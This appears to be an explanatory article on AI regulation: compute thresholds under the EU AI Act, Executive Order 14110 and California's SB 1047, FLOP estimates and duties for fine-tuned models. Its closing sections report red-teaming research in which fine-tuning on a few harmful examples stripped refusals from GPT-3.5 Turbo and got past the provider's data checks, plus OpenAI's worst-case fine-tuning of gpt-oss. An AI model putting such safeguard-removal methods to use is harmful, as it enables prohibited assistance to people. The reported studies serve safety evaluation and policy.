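# The regulatory gap between AI compute thresholds and rules for AI uses, including fine-tuned and general-purpose models

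## Rules for compute, rules for uses, and what lies between

The regulatory gap between compute thresholds and rules for uses of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the AI models and activities that neither kind of rule fully covers. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model, above which legal duties begin or are presumed to begin. An application-level rule applies to what someone does with an AI system, such as diagnosing patients, scoring loan applicants or policing, whatever model the system runs on. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A United States executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. The United Kingdom has kept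 mainly to a sector-led framework, in which existing regulators oversee AI within their own fields.

Rules for compute and rules for uses would largely overlap if the people who make an AI system also decided what it is for, as they did for a long time. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of task-specific systems start from a defined task, such as predicting which borrowers will default, train on examples with known outcomes, and often work alongside the customer. Everyone involved knows the final use. The AI Act uses the term general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) for a model that can competently do many different tasks and that others can build into many systems. Its developer has no particular use in mind during training, and the eventual user may belong to another company in another country.

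### Making a general-purpose model

Building a model starts with pre-training. A model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, in a fixed arrangement. The developer feeds it enormous quantities of text with some of the words hidden, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the hidden words a little better. The hidden words are themselves the correct answers, so nobody has to label the text by hand, and developers can use trillions of words. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), state-of-the-art runs often require tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can pay for them. The company that trains the original model is called the upstream developer.

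Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change its skills or behaviour. For example, clinical notes can teach a model medical shorthand, and examples of refusals can teach it which questions not to answer. The upstream developer usually does some fine-tuning before release, and other organisations may then do more. An organisation that changes a model someone else trained is called a downstream modifier. Wang and colleagues point out that a downstream modifier can fine-tune a model without knowing how the upstream developer built it, and that the upstream developer may not know how or why anyone is fine-tuning it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, the developer may have no record of who has done so.

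Deployment comes next, when an organisation uses the model, usually inside a larger product. The organisation can steer the model without changing its parameters, by writing careful instructions or connecting a database of documents. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer suggest both methods to companies that want to avoid the legal consequences of fine-tuning. Under the AI Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The Act places heavier duties on the provider, whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market. One product can therefore have two providers, one for the model and one for the system around it.

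### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training, counting repeats.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token, an estimate set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, so about four more. *Language Models are Few-Shot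 Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, explains that the backward pass takes more because it involves two calculations, one for the parameters and one for the model's intermediate results, and each takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

Take a model of 70 billion parameters and train it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little under two thirds of the EU threshold. The same model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

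The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token, and it omits part of the compute for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its input. According to the GPT-3 paper, attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers the formula alongside a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually used. At the chip speed and 50% utilisation assumed in one of the annex's examples, 10,000 chips would take about 15 days to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Providers may use either method, and the European Commission (2025) tolerates an error of 30%. Even with 30% added, the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter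 model stays below 10^25.

There is less agreement on which compute to count than on how to count it. The AI Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds little compute and organisations fine-tune the same model so often that measuring every version would be impractical. The EU total excludes inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses to answer, unless the answers become training data.

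### What each kind of rule lets a regulator observe

A regulator using a compute threshold can learn the size of a training run early, because developers plan such expensive runs in detail and can estimate the compute before training begins, but the regulator does not learn what anyone will do with the model. Heim and Koessler favour thresholds but acknowledge that compute is an indirect measure of risk. It correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with capability, which in turn correlates with risk, and none of these links is tight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also places compute further from risk than capability, which is itself an imperfect guide. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues found that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers get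 more of their gains from other stages. They still rate compute the best proxy available before deployment.

For these reasons Heim and Koessler want a threshold to serve only as an "initial filter". A model that crosses it would get closer scrutiny to determine which safeguards it needs. Where harm comes from the setting, as with discrimination in hiring or education, they would base the rules on the type of application rather than on compute.

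A hospital or banking regulator starts with how a system is used. It can examine how staff rely on the system, whom its errors hurt and whether the institution catches them. Wang and colleagues argue that rules should follow these facts, because the same model behaves differently once people have reworded its instructions, fine-tuned it or moved it to another workplace. They say rules for the model alone end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". But the sector regulator can learn little about how the model was made. The hospital it inspects bought a product from one company, which got the model from another, and the hospital is unlikely to hold records of the training data or the safety tests. The model's developer may also be abroad. Hacker and colleagues observe that small states can enforce their rules against local deployers but usually cannot reach a foreign developer's assets.

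Governments also regulate computing power directly, through controls on chips and data centres. Together with thresholds, these controls make up compute governance, which provides information about hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 such mechanisms, some in use and others speculative. American export controls restrict chips by their performance, but they include no means of verifying what a buyer does with a chip after the sale. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, in settings where nobody was trying to hide it. Power meters alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Identity checks on cloud customers come closest to revealing purpose because customers are asked what the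 computing is for, but the regulator has only their word. Thresholds depend on similar trust, since the review found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

### One model in three hands

Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model and releases it for general use. A medical-software company fine-tunes it on clinical notes and sells the result to a hospital. The table shows where each kind of rule applies under EU law.

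| | Original developer | Software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP | None |
| 10^25 FLOP threshold | Below it | Far below it | No training run to count |
| Rules for uses | No declared use, so none | Apply if it sells the product for diagnosis | Apply to what its staff do with the product |
| Chip and data-centre controls | Bear on the chips it buys or rents | Bear on a few rented chips at most | Little or no bearing |

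The developer has some duties despite staying under the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, though not a conclusive one. The provider of such a model must have, among other things, technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Further duties apply to systemic-risk models, those with the most advanced capabilities, and include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. These would apply to this developer only if the Commission designated its model as a systemic risk, which it can do below the threshold, as Bird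 & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains.

The software company's figure assumes three passes through a billion tokens of clinical notes, which takes about a five-thousandth of the original compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* sets out the Commission's reading that a modifier normally becomes the provider of a new model only when its own training compute exceeds a third of the original. The company is far below that threshold, so its duties depend on what it sells. Software for diagnosis can come under medical-device law, and Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* lists medical devices among the products through which an AI system becomes high-risk under the AI Act, with duties from 2 August 2028. If the company markets the same model as an aid for drafting letters to patients, it probably avoids the high-risk category.

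The hospital is a deployer, with lighter duties under the Act on top of ordinary health regulation and liability law. If doctors begin to ask the letter-drafting tool for diagnoses, the hospital may become the provider of a high-risk system, even if nobody retrains the model. Hacker and colleagues read Article 25 of the Act as shifting that role to a deployer who starts using a general-purpose system for a high-risk activity. The hospital would then be responsible for a model it neither trained nor fine-tuned.

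### Four kinds of gap

Experts dispute whether each of the four gaps below is harmful. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and consequences by default. They accept technical triggers such as compute only where use-based rules are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits exceed the harms. On this view, a model that escapes a threshold is often no cause for concern, because a rule about its use can deal with the harm when it arises. Heim and Koessler agree that other rules will deal with part of the risk from low-compute models, but they worry about large-scale harm to society. Wang and colleagues concede that after-the-fact remedies may be inadequate where damage is catastrophic or irreversible. The two sides disagree largely about how many models should be exceptions to use-based regulation.

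Modified models fall into a gap when a downstream modifier changes their risks, for example by removing safety training, but uses too little compute to acquire a model provider's duties. Hacker and colleagues would treat anyone who removes safety training as a developer, however little it costs. They criticise a Californian proposal that set the threshold at 10 million dollars of fine-tuning expenditure because it missed cheap but dangerous changes. They also think standard fine-tuning should not make a company a developer, because it leaves the important risks roughly unchanged and full duties would burden firms with no experience of safety testing. The gap does not arise when the original provider later fine-tunes its own model, because the Commission's guidelines, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes them, treat the result as the same model and the provider's duties continue.

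Capable models below a threshold are perhaps the hardest case to judge. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so models that would once have crossed a fixed threshold gradually fall below it. The 70-billion-parameter model might be weaker than most models above 10^25 FLOP or stronger than some of them, and its compute alone is not enough to tell. The Commission can narrow this gap by designating such models, if it learns of them in time. The argument against lowering the threshold is the cost to smaller firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about 7 million dollars, at optimistic prices and excluding staff and experiments. A run a tenth that size costs about a tenth as much.

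A third gap concerns general capability with no declared use. The AI Act's high-risk category depends on the provider's intended purpose. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a system cannot count as high-risk under the Act's list of high-risk uses if its intended purpose matches none of them. A general assistant that can find flaws in software or explain dangerous chemistry may have no listed purpose and no sector regulator. Those who find this tolerable can argue that criminal and liability law still apply to anyone who misuses the assistant, whatever its declared purpose or compute. They can add, with Wang and colleagues, that turning information into a weapon still depends on real-world skills and materials. These arguments are weaker when the harm is too large for a court to remedy.

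Internal deployment, the use of a model only inside the company that made it, can escape both compute rules and use rules. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, who place a model on the market, and Freshfields explains that phrase as making the model available commercially. A developer that keeps a model for its own research may never do so, however much compute the training took, and AI research is not on the list of high-risk uses. One argument for leaving such models alone is that fewer people depend on them, and Heim and Koessler treat breadth of use as one of the routes from capability to harm. The opposing argument is that someone can steal a model's parameters before its developer has sold anything, which is why Heim and Koessler want strong security in place during a large training run.

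## Training-compute thresholds enter the law, 2023 to 2024

Compute thresholds went from proposal to legislation in little more than a year. In May 2023, OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability, or on resources such as compute, as a starting point for regulating very advanced AI, and Microsoft thought compute might be the best criterion available. The first threshold to take effect came that October in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, according to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al.). The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 that August, but the governor vetoed it a month later.

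### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers were trying to regulate abilities that no model had yet shown. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary published soon after the Californian veto, calls these "anticipated" risks, such as a future model that gives an amateur real help in building a biological weapon. Developers cannot always foresee when an ability will appear. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how tests are scored, because many tests give a nearly correct answer the same score as a completely wrong one. Pistillo and colleagues accept that the choice of measure matters but reply that for many tasks only the exact answer is useful, so people who rely on the model would still be surprised by the jump.

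A regulator that wants to examine a model before release can't rely on its number of users, which is known only after release. Benchmark scores require a finished model, and a developer may be able to shift a model's score on one test without changing the model much. Training compute avoids these problems, and developers estimate it before training begins. Heim and Koessler also expect compute to remain useful for longer than benchmarks, which go out of date quickly.

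Compute thresholds are also hard to evade. If the model design and training method stay the same, a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model. Cloud companies can in principle confirm the total without seeing the training data or the model's design, although Ansari found that no government yet has its own technical means of checking. Heim and Koessler regard gains in algorithmic efficiency as progress across the field, not as evasion. That is fair to developers but does not help regulators much, because a model that falls under the threshold thanks to a better algorithm is no less capable than one whose developer cheated.

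Heim and Koessler consider compute's correlation with capability its most important feature and perhaps its most controversial. They acknowledged in 2024 that larger models had done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. They expected the link between compute and risk to loosen gradually, and it has since weakened.

Thresholds also spare small developers. At Heim and Koessler's price of 7 million dollars for 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^26 costs about 70 million, and few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model. This protection weakens over time because the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that pace, the 70-million-dollar run would cost about 35 million after two years and 18 million after four. Spending is also rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP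 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. One large company may account for many of those models, so the number of regulated firms would grow more slowly.

None of these reasons applies to small specialised models. When researchers had MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for drug discovery, search for the most toxic molecules instead, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Pistillo and colleagues concede that in some fields dangerous models need so little compute that a threshold does not restrict them in practice. Heim co-wrote both their article and *Training Compute Thresholds*, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than it looks, but neither claims that compute can identify every dangerous model.

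### Executive Order 14110

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety, for example by helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. A company had to report:

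- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how it protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and what it had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the reports had to include any test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to get approval before training or release. Heim and Koessler note that it did not strictly require them to run the tests either, though a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible.

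The reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological-sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. All these numbers were interim, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace them with technical conditions and update those regularly.

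The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by changing the type of number its chips handled. But it referred to a model "trained using" a quantity of computing power without specifying whether fine-tuning or generating artificial training data counted. Suppose a company used 10^24 operations to fine-tune a model that had already taken 1.2 × 10^26. The company would have to report if the original training counted toward the 10^26 threshold, but would be a hundred times below it if only its own work counted. The drafters did have modification in mind, because their definition of a dual-use model included models that somebody could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, even if they were released with safeguards. But the interim thresholds contained no rule for the person who modified the model.

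Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that, because of the word "primarily", a developer could also face the 10^26 threshold instead of 10^23 by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. She cites Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model that can work with biological sequences although most of its training data was something else. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the lower threshold about sixfold, but Hooker saw no sign that such models were decidedly riskier than earlier ones.

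As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, so the general threshold was tested on few models, if any. An order of June 2026 uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

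### Article 51 of the AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act gives two grounds for classifying a GPAI model as a systemic-risk model. The first is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced GPAI models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second ground is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the number of users.

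A provider whose model meets the condition, or will meet it, must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. It can then rebut the presumption by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply. Heim and Koessler welcome this option because compute is a crude indicator. They are less comfortable that a classification based on compute alone can require providers to reduce risks, and not only to investigate and report them. They propose that codes of practice vary the required measures according to evaluation results.

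The Act is more explicit than the American order about which compute counts. Its preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, but only where they are meant to improve the model before deployment. For example, if pre-training takes 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, generating artificial data 6 × 10^23 and fine-tuning 3 × 10^23, the total is 1.01 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. If only pre-training counted, as Heim and Koessler advise, the same model would be 8% below the threshold. However, the Act counts only floating-point operations, and Heim and Koessler recommend the broader American wording in case AI training moves to other kinds of arithmetic.

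The words "prior to deployment" did not settle what happens when someone else fine-tunes the model afterwards, which the Commission addressed in 2025 with its one-third rule. A developer could also stay under the threshold by training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The preamble counts the compute that produced those outputs but does not mention the compute that trained the teacher. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that this may not help the developer, since the Act also allows classification by indicators and benchmarks. The Commission would still have to become aware of the student model.

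The EU and the United States also aimed at different models. According to Heim and Koessler, frontier models in mid-2024 were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the American threshold of 10^26 was above every known model, while the European threshold of 10^25 covered several. Inflection-2 had officially crossed 10^25, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too. Heim and Koessler infer from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities that the EU meant its threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models. If they are right, the threshold should rise over time, and the Act gives the Commission power to change it. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

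### California's line for fine-tuning

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the same compute threshold as the executive order. The bill became the first to set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. An early version had no such threshold, but a model could count as having a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after fine-tuning, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A later version set the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final text added a minimum cost.

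The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as enrolled, defined a "covered model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Both costs were to be calculated using average market prices for cloud computing. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute figures, but the bill fixed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation.

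At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^26 operations cost 70 million dollars, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to exceed 100 million. Because compute keeps getting cheaper, the cost condition, rather than the compute condition, would increasingly have determined which models the law covered. This would have kept the law from spreading to small companies, but it would also have exempted increasingly capable models.

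Anyone who crossed the fine-tuning threshold became a "developer" and took on all of a developer's duties, including writing a safety protocol, being able to shut the model down, and undergoing annual independent audits from 2026. Those below the threshold had none of these duties. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the model's "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Critical harm meant mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and comparable disasters. Before training began, the developer had to describe in its protocol how it would test for risks from later modification.

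In the version that Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised in July, every copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative. The enrolled text repeated the 10-million-dollar condition in the definition of a derivative, so that, read literally, a fine-tuned copy qualified only if the fine-tuning cost more than 10 million dollars. This was probably a drafting mistake, because it dropped the cheapest modifications from the definition. The table shows what the enrolled definition would have meant for somebody fine-tuning a covered model, at 7 million dollars per 10^25 operations.

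| Fine-tuning compute | Cost | Status under the enrolled text | Who had duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $0.7 million | Literally neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative | Original developer, for the model it released |
| 2 × 10^25 | $14 million | Derivative | Original developer, for the model and the derivative |
| 4 × 10^25 | $28 million | New covered model | Modifier, as the new model's developer |

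The oddity would probably not have excused the original developer in the first case, because its testing still had to address the possibility that someone would modify the model dangerously. This also answers part of Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer's objection that the 10-million-dollar line missed cheap but dangerous changes. The bill exempted those who made such changes, but it required the upstream developer to plan for them. An upstream developer may not be able to do this for an open-weight model, because it has no control over copies on other people's computers. The shutdown duty accordingly covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

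The threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 30% of 10^26, was also very high compared with ordinary practice. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pre-training compute, and at about 14% in the highest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Almost every downstream modifier would have remained below the threshold, leaving the upstream developer with nearly all the responsibility. The software company in the earlier example, which used 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune a model on clinical notes, would have had no duties, and neither would the developer of that 70-billion-parameter model.

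The enrolled bill went further than either of the other instruments on internal deployment. Foley & Lardner had found it unclear how the July version would affect companies that kept their models in-house. The enrolled text barred developers from using a covered model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On its face, that included internal use.

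### The veto

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill did not take into account where models are used. He asked whether to regulate by cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", as quoted in Transformer. The law firm Pillsbury had already described the bill as part of a debate about whether to regulate models and their developers or the uses of AI.

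Newsom's objection is strong for harms that depend on where a model is used. A model that ranks job applicants can discriminate regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But SB 1047 was about weapons and large cyberattacks, for which the setting is a weaker guide to risk. A general assistant in a school or an office could explain how to attack a power grid as well as one in a laboratory, and an application-level rule would catch that only if it covered general assistants. The objection to using compute as the threshold is better founded, since a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations might give the same help.

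Newsom's alternative of evaluating actual risks also leaves the practical problem of deciding whose risks to evaluate. If size and cost play no part, either every developer has to run the tests or the regulator has to choose developers on some other basis.

### A filter or a measure of risk

By then Hooker, the head of Cohere For AI, had published an essay making the fullest case against thresholds. Cohere For AI belongs to the AI developer Cohere, whose policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* drew on the essay. Cohere had a commercial interest in the outcome, as did Microsoft and OpenAI when they suggested thresholds.

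Hooker argues that thresholds "are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She observes that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. To justify a number, a government would have to know which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and researchers are poor at predicting this. Scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, hold for a model's error in predicting text. Performance on particular tasks is much less regular, although code generation has scaled predictably over ten orders of magnitude. The statistical evidence is also limited, since each data point is a whole model and many scaling laws are fitted to fewer than 100 models.

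Hooker also shows how much small models had improved. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, a model of 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This evidence against compute thresholds is weaker than it appears, because it concerns parameter counts, and a model with a twentieth of the parameters needs the same compute if its developer trains it on twenty times as much text. Her other point is harder to answer. Compute used after training, when a model reasons at length or searches documents, can add a great deal of capability without changing the model's training total.

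Part of Hooker's criticism concerns measurement. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for each input, and early rules did not specify whether to count all the parts or only the active ones. Hooker would count them all. Early rules also did not explain how to count several models that work together in one product. Compute totals do not reflect safety work either, so two models with the same total rank equally even if only one has had safety training. Clearer guidance can fix the counting problems, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines dealt with some of them, but guidance cannot make compute reflect safety training.

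Heim and Koessler, who published in the same year, agree with much of this and cite Hooker when they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They think she misrepresents the laws, which they say mostly use compute as the initial filter they recommend. They propose matching the burden of a duty to the quality of the evidence behind it, so that a rough indicator triggers light duties such as notification and a precise one triggers heavier duties. Other laws work like this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, although a platform's size does not prove that it is harmful. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full ecological assessment.

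Transformer also argues that if regulators dropped compute thresholds and tested directly for dangerous capabilities, every new model would need expensive tests, most of which would find nothing. It says start-ups would find these tests harder to afford than large companies would. Transformer accepts that newer models gain more of their ability outside pre-training, and suggests counting other kinds of compute towards the threshold or also covering models with capabilities similar to those above it.

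Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index combining compute with other indicators, including benchmarks for the risks that concern them, and examine the top 5 to 10%. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median. Ranking models within categories would account for biology models, which need far less compute than language models. The proposal would guarantee that some current models get scrutiny every year. However, a developer could not know before training whether its model would rank high enough to be examined, and the regulator would need benchmark results even for the models it did not examine. Because the ranking is relative, the regulator would still examine only the top 5 to 10% if most models became able to help with a biological weapon.

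The filter argument works well for harmless models that cross the threshold, because their providers only have to submit a notification and run some tests, and under the AI Act they can contest the classification. It is much weaker for dangerous models that stay below the threshold, because nobody runs the second stage of tests on them. The executive order's interim rules and SB 1047 had no general way to bring in such models. The Commission can designate them under the AI Act, but only if it learns of them. Heim and Koessler suggest setting a threshold about ten times lower than otherwise necessary, to allow for later improvements to a trained model. At their prices, that would lower a $70 million threshold to $7 million and bring in many of the smaller developers that thresholds are supposed to spare.

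## What fine-tuning changes, and how little compute it takes

Even a threshold ten times lower than the EU's would be far above the compute of an ordinary fine-tuning job. Suppose a company fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 100 million tokens of its own documents, roughly the text of 750 books. The formula for training compute gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

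The fine-tuning job uses less than one hundred-thousandth of 10^25 floating-point operations. Because the original training and the fine-tuning involve the same parameters, the job's share of the original compute is the ratio of the tokens, 100 million to 15 trillion, or 1 in 150,000. At Heim and Koessler's price, the compute would cost about 30 dollars. To reach the Commission's threshold for modifiers, a third of the original compute, the company would need to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens.

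Many fine-tuning jobs take less compute. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The computer can then skip most of the calculation of how to adjust the parameters, which is about a third of the work, so the same job takes about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg still rank fine-tuning among the most compute-intensive ways of customising a model, just below distillation, which trains a student model on a larger model's answers.

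A fine-tuning job of this size can make a model more skilled in a narrow field, which is usually the purpose. It can also weaken the safeguards the upstream developer trained into the model, or change its general behaviour in ways nobody intended. The training data largely determines which of these happens.

### New skill in a narrow field

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports estimates of how much developers can improve a finished model with little additional compute. The estimates use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques studied, which included methods other than fine-tuning, improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning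 typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

A fivefold gain would let the 70-billion-parameter model match, on that benchmark, a model trained with about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the EU threshold, though its own compute total would hardly change. But the gain applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. If fine-tuning makes a model much better at reading clinical notes, its performance on other tasks does not rise to that of a model trained with five times the compute.

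There is also reason to expect a limit on how much new skill fine-tuning can add. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that changes which ones the model displays. If so, a modifier with a small budget can bring out or sharpen what the model learned in pre-training, but cannot add much new capability.

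OpenAI tested how capable fine-tuning could make gpt-oss, an open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who had expert staff and a seven-figure dollar compute budget but could not train such a model from scratch. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above human experts. Part of the gain came from removing the refusals and part from greater ability in biology. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

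Overall, the fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, it was only slightly better than other open-weight models, and the comparison probably overstates its lead because Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group also concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level.

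OpenAI had an interest in this result because it was deciding whether to release the model. The result also depends on the starting model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model already contains, the same effort will produce more dangerous models as open-weight models improve.

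Compute is a better indicator of new skill than of the other two effects. At Heim and Koessler's price, 1 million dollars buys about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 33,000 times as much as the ordinary job uses, and a cloud company could notice a customer using that much. But a large fine-tuning run is more likely to come from a business improving its product than from an attacker, and the amount of compute does not show which it is.

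### Loss of safeguards

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, the refusals that an upstream developer trains into a model also often suppress a capability without removing it. Later fine-tuning can undo these refusals.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning can make a model less safe. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's own service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the developers prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers with the worst grade.

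Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not stop the experiment. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publication, and the company may have strengthened its checks since.

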